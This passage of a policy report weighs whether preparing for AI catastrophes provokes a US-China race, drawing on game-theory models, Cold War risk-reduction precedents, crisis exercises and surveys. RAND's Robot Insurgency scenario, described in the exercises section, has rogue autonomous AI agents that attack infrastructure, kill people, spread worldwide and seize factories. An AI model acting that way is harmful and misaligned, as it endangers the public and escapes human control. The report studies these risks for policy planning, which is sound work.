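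*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a related bargain in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Because the reward comes during the competition, no one has to refuse help to disaster victims.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat a country as one decision-maker, which leaves out competition between its companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide companies' choices, while Fudenberg and Koh study companies and only suggest that their results might apply to the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the "suicide region" that the Lowy Institute described, lists the absence of private actors as a limitation.

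Each government also acts on its own estimate of *D*, the harm from a disaster, and can't easily check the other's. If one estimates 120 and the other 300, the more optimistic government goes fast and the other holds back, even if they agree on everything else.

Repeated dealings could sustain cooperation even when racing is the better choice in a single round. With *D* at 120, a state that breaks a pattern of mutual restraint gets 50 instead of 44 in that round. If its rival then goes fast in every later round, the state gets 2 instead of 44 each time. Breaking the pattern brings no expected gain if each round has at least a one-in-eight chance of being followed by another.

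But the repeated game might end once a state wins the race. In the repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues assume that AGI has some chance of arriving in each round. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and ordinary AI development brings large benefits in the meantime. States have much less to lose by racing if they think the final round has come.

The two-state example also assumes that preparedness reduces the damage from a disaster, but it might instead reduce the chance of one. Cutting every chance by the same proportion has the same effect as cutting *D*, while cutting each by the same number of percentage points leaves the incentives unchanged. Suppose an incident channel prevents misunderstandings and so lowers the chance of disaster by 3 percentage points however fast the states go, to 2%, 22% and 37%. With *D* still at 300, both states hold back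 and each expects 44, and neither has to threaten to refuse help.

### Racing when it doesn't pay

All of these calculations assume that leaders understand their own interests. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. Chess champions might play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, but that wouldn't make it a chess tournament. Similarly, companies and governments may rush to build AI even if going fast is bad for them.

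Grace compares the competitors in an AI race to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so a rival's hurry to get one is a poor reason to want the biggest horse. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* similarly disputes the claim that one side must build AGI because the other will.

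If Grace is right, we can infer little from the speed of AI development about whether the real harm from a disaster is above or below the cut-offs. Her argument also changes the case for preparedness, because states that are already racing by mistake have no restraint to lose. If *D* is 300 and both states race by mistake, each expects −70, and reducing *D* to 120 raises that to 2. Persuading both to hold back would be better still, since each would then expect 35. But the persuasion would have to work before the protection was in place, because once *D* is 120, going fast really is in each state's interest.

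## What happened when states prepared for other catastrophes?

The formal models can be compared with how states prepared for other dangers. Since the 1960s, rival governments have opened hotlines, agreed on rules for their warships and watched for missiles together. They have also built missile defences and shelters, and done secret research on germs. Some of these measures helped rivals through tense moments, and others gave them a reason to build more weapons.

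### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, notes that the idea of a direct line had come up in 1958 but led to no agreement. After the crisis, the two governments took only about six months to agree on one. The line, a pair of teletype machines, opened in August 1963. The deal was their first bilateral arms control agreement, and Kennedy (1963) hoped that "other more encompassing measures" would follow.

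The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged 20 hotline messages during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. A commentary on the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the hotline says the United States used it to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet in the Mediterranean. But on 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting within hours. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American warships closer to Syria in response. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. Later leaders also used it to apply pressure. In October 2016 President Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin against interfering in the US election through hacking, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

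The hotline did not visibly slow the arms race. *Reimagining Risk Reduction* (Sokov, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the United States had seven to 20 times the strategic nuclear strength of the Soviet Union in 1962. The Soviet Union closed most of that gap over the following decade. A partial ban on nuclear tests came about six weeks after the hotline agreement, but fear from the Cuban missile crisis probably explains both.

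In 1971 the two countries went further and promised to tell each other about certain accidents. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) addresses the risk that a malfunction or an unauthorised act could start a nuclear war despite elaborate precautions. Each government agreed to improve its safeguards, give notice of missile tests aimed in the other's direction, and immediately report any unexplained incident that might lead to war.

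This agreement is a close precedent for reporting AI incidents because it requires a government to admit its own failures. It is still in force, but governments may not have followed it when doing so was embarrassing. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles, and one officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to raise the alarm. The agreement covers false alarms like this one, but the outside world learned of the incident only in the 1990s, so the Soviet government seems not to have reported it.

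### Rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft often harassed each other at sea, and in 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while making close passes over an American aircraft carrier. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two navies promised to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals and stop staging mock attacks on each other. They also agreed to report incidents through their naval attachés and to meet every year, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

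Pedrozo (2012) reports in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that the number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them. Pedrozo gives the agreement part of the credit.

The annual meetings helped the agreement survive bad years. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet forces of repeatedly breaking the rules around one of its ships. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that American commanders considered postponing that year's meeting in Moscow. A legal adviser dissuaded them by pointing out that the meeting was the place to complain about violations.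 The Americans went, but skipped the lavish parties. In 1983 the US Navy secretary said that patterns of Soviet harassment stopped after his side raised them at these meetings, and that his own pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints.

Historians disagree about how much this mattered. The two navies had fewer collisions but went on competing. Zhang's *Beyond Competition* argues from American records that each government wanted to reduce incidents in whatever way suited its other military aims, and that the agreement only changed the form of the confrontation. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who commanded the US Navy when the agreement was signed, still said in 1974 that his country had lost control of the sea lanes to the Soviet Union.

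### A message centre that kept working

In 1983, a group led by the US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres where American and Soviet officials would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and discuss their nuclear plans. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two governments agreed to create in 1987 did much less. Gottemoeller and Zhukov explain in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that the centres mainly pass on notifications required by treaties, such as warnings of missile launches, over a line that staff test every two hours.

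Because officials use the centre's line every day, it is ready when something unusual happens. On 11 September 2001, the United States raised the alert level of its forces while the Pentagon's own link to the Russian military was down. The State Department used the centre's line to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with January 1995, when Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Norway had told the Russian foreign ministry about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the crews. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) reports that President Boris Yeltsin came within eight minutes of launching a counterattack, while Sokov and colleagues say the Russian system quickly resolved the problem by itself. A warning about a runaway AI agent could get stuck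 in a foreign ministry, as Norway's did.

The centres also kept operating after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. That year, the United States sent Russia 1,182 notifications under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, but both countries continued to announce missile launches. In late 2024, Russia used the centres to notify Washington about a missile it launched at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, according to Sokov and colleagues.

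Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, has reason to think well of the centres, but she and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence that they have prevented an accidental escalation. There is clearer evidence that a dull technical channel can keep running when almost all other relations between two governments have broken down.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

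According to *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023), the United States and China set up a presidential hotline in 1998, a line between their defence ministries in 2008 and one for incidents in space in 2015. American officials have often failed to get through in a crisis.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the 24 Americans made an emergency landing on the island. President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin and never got through, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. A State Department official interviewed in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) recalls that the American ambassador needed almost 12 hours to get a meeting. It was a Sunday, and most of China's leaders were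 out of town planting trees for Arbor Day.

A better telephone would not have solved the other problems he describes. The foreign ministry promised that American diplomats could see the crew, but the armed forces made them wait. Jiang had not delegated the matter, so talks almost stopped when he left for Latin America. China released the crew after 11 days, once the two governments had negotiated a letter in which the United States said it was sorry for the pilot's death and the landing but did not accept blame for the collision.

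The 2008 defence line was meant to improve on this, but one side must request a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. In March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, an adviser to the US Navy remembers that the line "just rang", and the two militaries spoke about a day later. In February 2023, hours after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere", according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

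Chen reports several explanations for this pattern. Chinese officials have little freedom to talk before their leaders decide what to say. Discussing safety near China's coast could look like accepting American patrols there. Chinese military writers also see a crisis as a chance to pursue political goals, so answering early might seem like giving in. Fortune adds that Chinese leaders see the hotline as a way for Americans to avoid the consequences of a provocation.

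China has answered calls from the US when it wanted information. In January 2021, after a mob attacked the US Capitol, America's top general called his Chinese counterpart to say that the US government was stable and would not attack China. They talked for over an hour. Chen thinks China took the call largely because its leaders were unsure where American politics was heading.

Chen therefore wants to keep the hotline for real emergencies. Gottemoeller and Zhukov would rather get China used to routine messages that officials can send without asking their superiors each time. Some evidence supports their approach. China told the United States about a long-range missile test in September 2024, and the United States gave China similar notice weeks later. But routine contact alone may not be enough. A former Pentagon official who negotiated the 2008 line told Fortune that Chinese staff picked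 up for test calls and holiday greetings, but promised to call back about anything sensitive.

Other governments have ignored their hotlines too. Sokov and colleagues report that Russia's defence ministry refused American calls for several months in 2022. That same year, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and did not call, even though the two countries had several hotlines.

### Watching for missiles on New Year's Eve

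In the late 1990s, many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that these computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. The Pentagon worried that Russian early-warning screens might go blank, a senior official told Congress, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center* (1999). It did not expect the computer failures to launch any missiles.

The United States and Russia set up a temporary Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability in Colorado, which cost $4.5 million. From the last days of December, crews of three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators watched American early-warning data together. If someone launched a missile, the crew would tell Moscow over a secure phone line. The Los Angeles Times reports that they could share only seven facts about each launch, such as the time, direction and expected place of impact.

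The centre was never tested, because no false alarm occurred. It also almost did not open. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on the project in September 1998, but Russia pulled out the following spring when NATO bombed Yugoslavia. Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000) says Russia returned only after months of American persuasion. Russia sent 19 officers but refused to host Americans at its own command centres or to share its electronic data. Some analysts suspected that it did not want to reveal how badly its warning system had decayed.

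American officials hoped to follow this with a permanent centre in Moscow. A former missile officer quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* estimated that the two warning systems together would perform 20 to 70 percent better than either alone. The governments agreed to build the centre in June 2000, but disputes over legal liability and other matters held it up, and it never opened. Unlike the millennium project, the permanent centre had no fixed deadline.

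### Agreements after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power plant detected the fallout two days later, before the Soviet government had admitted the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) says experts from 62 countries drafted two conventions within five weeks that summer. Governments adopted both on 26 September. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed them immediately.

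One convention requires a state to give notice of an accident that could spread dangerous radioactive material to another country. The other, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, sets up a way to ask for help, and a state that receives a request decides whether it can help and on what terms. Neither superpower had to expose its nuclear forces, because the notification duty doesn't cover nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl’s Legacy* reported during the talks that the great powers opposed covering fallout from weapons tests.

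The negotiators also started from existing guidelines, which the agency had published on emergency assistance in 1984 and on sharing information about accidents in 1985. Chernobyl made governments willing to turn these guidelines into binding agreements.

The notification convention has 136 parties, but a government can still choose not to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive cloud that French experts traced to the region between the Volga and the Urals. No country reported an accident, and Russia denied responsibility. Other countries could at least detect the radiation and estimate where it came from, but they might not be able to detect or trace an AI agent that broke into their networks.

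### Missile defence

By 1967, American strategists had come to think that systems for shooting down incoming missiles caused an arms race, even though such systems seem purely protective. Kosygin argued that year that they did not. A simple example shows the strategists' reasoning. Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds a defence that can stop 100. If the other attacked with all its warheads, the defence would barely matter. But if the defended state struck first and destroyed 900 of its rival's warheads, it could then stop the remaining 100. The rival would see the defence as most useful to an attacker, and would probably respond by building more warheads.

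When the Soviet Union built a missile defence around Moscow in the 1960s, American officials cited it as a reason to put several warheads on each of their own missiles. They also suspected the Soviet Union of building a larger missile defence near Tallinn, but that system turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. The US military also wanted the new missiles for other reasons, such as covering more targets, so historians dispute how much the Soviet defences influenced the decision.

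The US and Soviet governments agreed to limit missile defences in May 1972, one day after their navies' agreement on incidents at sea. The *Treaty Between the USA and the USSR* (1972) on anti-ballistic missile systems says that such limits would help in "curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Each country could defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and the two governments cut this to one site each in 1974. The limits left most people in both countries exposed to nuclear attack, which made it harder for either government to think it could win a nuclear war.

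The treaty probably removed one reason to build more warheads, but both countries still added thousands over the next decade. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a research programme for a much larger defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the announcement made Soviet leaders more fearful of American intentions, shortly before the false alarm that Petrov handled. Reagan offered to share the technology, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously when the United States would not even share dairy equipment.

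The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, in 2002. When Putin presented several new nuclear weapons in 2018, he said that Russia had developed them in response. This is an unusually direct case of a state blaming a rival's defences for its own weapons, though Putin also had reasons to make Russia's build-up look like America's fault.

### Shelters and evacuation plans

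Soviet shelters worried some Americans in the 1970s, even though shelters cannot hurt anyone. Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that Soviet leaders might be more willing to threaten nuclear war if they could protect enough of their people, and that the United States therefore needed stronger forces. He feared risk compensation by a rival, as in the two-state example. In 1978 the CIA concluded that Soviet civil defence could save many lives if people had time to evacuate, but would not make Soviet leaders willing to take greater risks with nuclear war.

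Switzerland had a more thorough programme. From the 1960s it required shelters in new buildings, and it eventually had shelter space for its whole population. Its neighbours had no reason to be alarmed, because Switzerland had no nuclear weapons to threaten them with. Swiss and Soviet shelters were much the same, so American alarm about the Soviet programme must have come from the Soviet Union's missiles.

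### Secret defences against germs

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but allows research into protection against them. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme, using a network of civilian laboratories as cover. Some people who worked in the programme later said they had believed the United States was cheating too, although President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

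Visits to laboratories did not settle suspicions about secret biological weapons programmes. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, toured American laboratories in December 1991 and later wrote that he found no sign of a weapons programme. He said his superiors still wanted a report claiming there was one. American and British inspectors also visited Russian sites in the early 1990s, but Russia never opened its military laboratories and the visits soon ended.

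In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly reproduced parts of foreign germ-weapons programmes to learn how to defend against them. Officials said this was legal defensive work. Critics replied that the United States would have objected strongly if another country had done the same in secret, and that Washington had left the projects out of the yearly declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange to build confidence.

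Later that autumn, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, although an expert review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, this was capability spillover within a single laboratory. The government increased biodefence spending from hundreds of millions of dollars a year to billions, which gave many more people access to dangerous germs.

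It is hard to say whether defensive research has made other countries build germ weapons. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after the American one had ended, so American biodefence can't have been the main cause. But secrecy made it easier for officials on each side to believe the worst about the other.

### Which explanation fits the cases?

Four things might explain why some preparations calmed rivals and others alarmed them. The table compares the main cases.

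| Preparation | Clearly defensive? | Weakened a rival's deterrent? | Did both sides fear the same event? | Did it follow a disaster or scare? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, Cuba | It lasted, but the arms race continued |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Yes | No | Yes | Years of smaller accidents | Fewer incidents, continued naval rivalry |
| 1987 message centres | Yes | No | Yes | Scares in 1983 | Decades of regular use |
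| US-China hotlines | Yes | No | Only partly | Yes, a crisis over Taiwan in 1995–96 | Often unanswered in crises |
| Year 2000 centre | Yes | No | Yes | No, but it had a deadline | It worked briefly, and no permanent centre opened |
| Chernobyl conventions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Wide membership, uneven reporting |
| Missile defence | It seemed so | Yes | No | No | More offensive weapons |
| Soviet shelters | Yes | Some Americans thought so | No | No | American calls for stronger forces |
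| Secret biodefence | No | No | Only partly | No | Lasting suspicion |

The table isn't enough to settle the question, because it covers only a few well-known cases and several explanations often predict the same outcome. But shelters and interceptors looked defensive and still caused alarm, which is evidence against the idea that preparation is safe if it looks defensive. Looking defensive may still help, since the biodefence work raised suspicion largely because outsiders could not tell what it was for.

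AI safety testing resembles biodefence in this respect, because a rival that discovered a secret team getting models to attempt cyberattacks would reasonably wonder what else the team was preparing. The analogy is limited, because germ weapons are illegal and nobody sells them, whereas companies sell many of the AI models that governments test. Chinese researchers can run their own tests on a public American model but not on one that a company keeps to itself, so secrecy about unreleased models is the closer parallel to biodefence.

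Missile defence is the clearest case of a preparation that alarmed a rival by weakening its deterrent. The same effect explains why Soviet shelters caused alarm and Swiss ones did not. In AI, it applies most directly to mutual assured AI malfunction, in which states would deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. If states relied on that threat, a well-protected data centre would alarm a rival for the same reason as a missile shield. An incident channel or a plan to restart ports would not weaken the threat. A treaty limiting protection against sabotage would be much harder to write than the 1972 missile treaty, because negotiators then could count interceptors and set a limit of 100. Nobody knows how to measure how much a company's security improvements reduce a rival's ability to sabotage it.

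States seem to need a shared threat to cooperate, but they can disagree about whether a threat is shared. Sokov and colleagues say Cold War measures succeeded because both sides feared accidental war, had roughly equal nuclear forces and faced a fairly stable status quo. In 2001 and 2023 neither the United States nor China wanted a war, but Beijing saw an American provocation rather than a common danger. The call in January 2021 went better because it gave China information it wanted. Beijing should also have reason to answer a warning that a runaway AI agent has entered a Chinese port, at least until it concludes that Washington is to blame.

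AI is also a harder case than fallout or the year 2000 computer fault. No government hoped to gain from those, but Washington and Beijing both hope to gain a great deal from AI, and some leaders doubt that anyone could lose control of it. There is less parity too, since the United States has most of the world's leading AI computing power. Pedrozo objected to a US-China version of the naval agreement, warning that treating China's navy as an equal would raise its prestige and could win it a larger share of the military budget. Talks between equals could conceivably do the same for an AI agency, although nobody has shown that this happened with the Soviet navy.

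A recent disaster speeds up agreement but is neither necessary nor sufficient. The officers in Colorado were preparing for something that had not happened yet. After the 2001 collision, it took seven years to set up a defence hotline, and China often declined to use it. The AI incident channel of September 2026 fits the usual pattern fairly well. Kelly and colleagues note that American officials announced plans for it about two months after the first disclosures of break-ins by AI agents. The main difference is that governments survived Cuba and Chernobyl and could learn from them, whereas if people permanently lost control of an AI system, they might have no chance to write an agreement afterwards.

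The table also leaves out who controls the dangerous technology. Navies and missile forces follow orders, so a promise by their governments covers most of what could go wrong. Pedrozo points out that from 2005 to 2009 most Chinese harassment of American ships came from civilian agencies, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not have bound. Private companies run most of the AI systems that governments would be making promises about, and no official in Washington can yet sign an agreement on behalf of the American companies the way an admiral could for every captain in the Soviet fleet in 1972.

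## What do crisis exercises and expert studies show?

No government has yet had to manage an AI catastrophe, so researchers have asked officials and experts to role-play one. In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of decision-makers, hear news of an invented crisis and discuss what to do. Opinion surveys and expert polls provide some evidence about which measures people would support before a crisis.

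### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has run one of the largest series of crisis exercises. Each exercise lasts two hours, needs no preparation and usually has 10 to 16 players, who typically play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and gets worse halfway through. Girven, a RAND researcher, reports that by autumn 2025 RAND had run nine scenarios a total of 52 times, for more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

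*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise about a race to AGI. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already crossed what it considers the threshold for AGI, and asks the government for support.

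Players disagreed about how to respond, largely according to what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage were more willing to consider steps that could destabilise relations with China, and they wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. Players often proposed more investment and looser energy rules, and some proposals to help AI companies included access to classified data.

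This fits the suggestion that a warning's effect depends on its content. But the exercise can't show that fear of AI changed the players' advice, because they were already afraid when they arrived, and no one tested whether persuading a random half of them that AI was dangerous would change what they advised. It also can't show what starts a race, because RAND wrote one into the first briefing.

The same problem affects a larger set of exercises on biological weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups rush to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would threaten nobody and help other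 countries too. They also wanted more intelligence and counterintelligence work, which a rival would be less likely to welcome. They debated where to set thresholds for escalation and deterrence, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

### A cyberattack with no clear culprit

In the RAND exercise most relevant to joint planning, players at first don't know who is attacking. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran the exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025, and describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (2025). In the scenario, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later in the story, players learn that autonomous AI agents are responsible. The agents have no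 known motive, are spreading worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

The four groups had 50 players. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last group was made up entirely of officials.

In every run, players argued in the first half about who was behind the attack, because their preferred response depended on it.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | Role for China |
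|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks before the agent spreads | Essential partner |

Players considered these responses incompatible. A government that mobilised against China on the first day and discovered a rogue agent on the seventh would have to ask a country it had just threatened for help. Players also found it hard to wait, because uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive action. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

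Once players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to cooperate with China and wished the United States had set up a back channel to Beijing beforehand. One group pointed out that the agents might already control much of the world's telecommunications, so governments would need a separate, trusted way to talk.

This is probably the best support any exercise gives for an incident channel, but it is weaker than the agreement among the groups suggests. By that point RAND had told the players the truth, whereas real officials would have to decide whether to believe their own analysts, or Beijing. No Chinese team was there to answer the call. None of the four runs tested whether a warning from China during the first week would have settled the argument about attribution, or whether players would have dismissed it as a cover story.

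The same players also made requests that could feed competition. In every run, some argued that defending against AI attacks would take better AI, and wanted plans for developing and deploying it quickly during a crisis. All four groups wanted tools for attacking the rogue agent, and the Chinese government would have good reason to fear such tools. Suggestions ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics.

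Some of the players' requests would also need help from abroad. The players doubted that the government could selectively shut down dangerous robots and vehicles, and noted that foreign manufacturers make many of these machines.

### Exercises outside the United States

RAND's European branch has used the same method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In three sessions, Shamir and colleagues asked groups of 15 to 20 officials to act as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government had funded, to carry out cyberattacks. Halfway through, an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards appeared, and the government lost whatever influence it had through FlowGPT's developer.

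In the exercise, officials debated whether they were in a crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance on what would count as one. They depended on FlowGPT's developer for information about its risks. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. Having to admit this would give a government just as much reason to delay warning another country. The players discussed whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or also with possible adversaries, a choice governments would also face before using an incident channel.

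Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security in spring 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, draws on the exercise to urge governments to prepare immediately for the most difficult scenarios, but calls its findings preliminary. *Responding to the Unknown* describes a more ambiguous scenario run by the Institute for Security and Technology. Players receive unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then see signs of foreign interference.

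### When someone plays China

*Intelligence Rising* is a board game about the development of advanced AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that it usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A game takes four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, who co-created the game and also wrote the framework for managing loss of control, told Axios that attempts at a much shorter version had failed. The longer format gives teams time to see how rivals react to their choices, which players in RAND's two-hour format can't do.

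*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. The facilitators saw races destabilise the imagined world and considered international cooperation crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Teams repeatedly reached international agreements, but these were often fragile. The facilitators' impressions are useful because they have watched many games, but they also help run the game and know what they want players to learn from it. They did not compare prepared teams with unprepared ones.

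It is also hard to know how well a Western player can represent Beijing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gave the role to an AI agent instead. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two congressional committees played the US government in July 2026 against an agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent may imitate Chinese attacks well, but it would be a poor guide to whether China would answer a warning, because records of hacking contain little about cooperation.

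Chinese experts took part in at least one relevant role-play, during unofficial talks with Americans that DefenseScoop (2024) describes. In the scenario, a faulty algorithm causes one imaginary country's weapon to hit another's plane, killing the pilot. The exercise was partly about proving that nobody intended the strike. An official told DefenseScoop that participants quickly saw that, in relations as tense as those between the United States and China, neither side would believe the other's explanation without a great deal of earlier work on safety standards and transparency.

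This is only one person's account, but it complicates the RAND result. American players wanted a line to Beijing in an emergency, and the role-play suggests that a line alone would not make an honest message believable. Around 2020, DefenseScoop reports, the experts were working on some of the groundwork by developing shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

### What experts thought was feasible

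In a *Delphi study*, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can reconsider their answers after seeing the group's views. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) describe a three-round study they ran for RAND with 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy. The experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of measures were for making AI developers reduce the chance of catastrophe.

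The experts considered most of the categories uncertain on both counts, and became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. The experts also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

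The study asked about incentives for developers rather than cooperation between states, and none of these best- and worst-rated categories is an international arrangement. The results are still somewhat relevant to joint planning. An incident channel depends on companies telling their government what went wrong, so the experts' preference for rewarding disclosure is mildly encouraging. But an agreement to slow down would need the audits and restrictions they rated worst.

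The ratings are also dated, because the experts answered in January and February 2025, about a year and a half before the first disclosures of break-ins by AI agents. The US government has since agreed to an incident channel with China, which might make experts more hopeful, at least about disclosure. All 24 experts were from one country, so their ratings don't show what Chinese or European experts would accept.

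### Does talk of a race change what people support?

A randomised survey experiment can separate the effect of a message from people's existing beliefs. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes one in which American adults read one of three short articles or no article. One article urged the United States to stay ahead of China, another warned that an AI arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third appealed to common humanity. Everyone then rated two statements, one favouring more investment in military AI and the other favouring cooperation with China.

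Most of the messages had little effect, but the warning about the dangers of an arms race reduced agreement with more military investment by 27%. Readers of that warning were also more likely to see investment and cooperation as conflicting, while the other groups agreed about equally with the statements on investment and cooperation. GovAI (2019) concluded that anyone warning about the dangers of an arms race has to explain the trade-offs between policies.

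A warning can reduce support for building up, at least right after people read it. This is some evidence that not all talk of catastrophe pushes countries to race. But the article warned about war between countries, not about AI escaping control, and nobody read about a country preparing for a disaster. The result also predates ChatGPT, and people who have used AI since then may respond differently.

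Recent polls are harder to interpret because their results depend on the wording. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, most respondents rated American leadership as important on a scale from 0 to 10. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* made voters choose in April 2026, and most preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of creative workers who want limits on AI. These findings are compatible, since people can want the United States to lead and still prefer safety when they have to choose.

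There is less evidence from China. The Jamestown Foundation reports a survey in which students at elite Chinese universities ranked misaligned AI as the least likely cause of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. They still leaned towards the view that safe AI would require cooperation between the United States and China. Some students at these universities will become officials, but their views may not match those of current officials. If Chinese officials do think similarly, American negotiators may not need to convince them that AI could end humanity before proposing joint plans.

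### An exercise that would test the arms-race claim

Most of these exercises have mainly American players. The players lose nothing if they choose badly, and many took part because they were already interested in AI policy. Running more exercises of the same kind would not show whether preparing for AI catastrophes fuels an arms race, because all the players start out equally unprepared.

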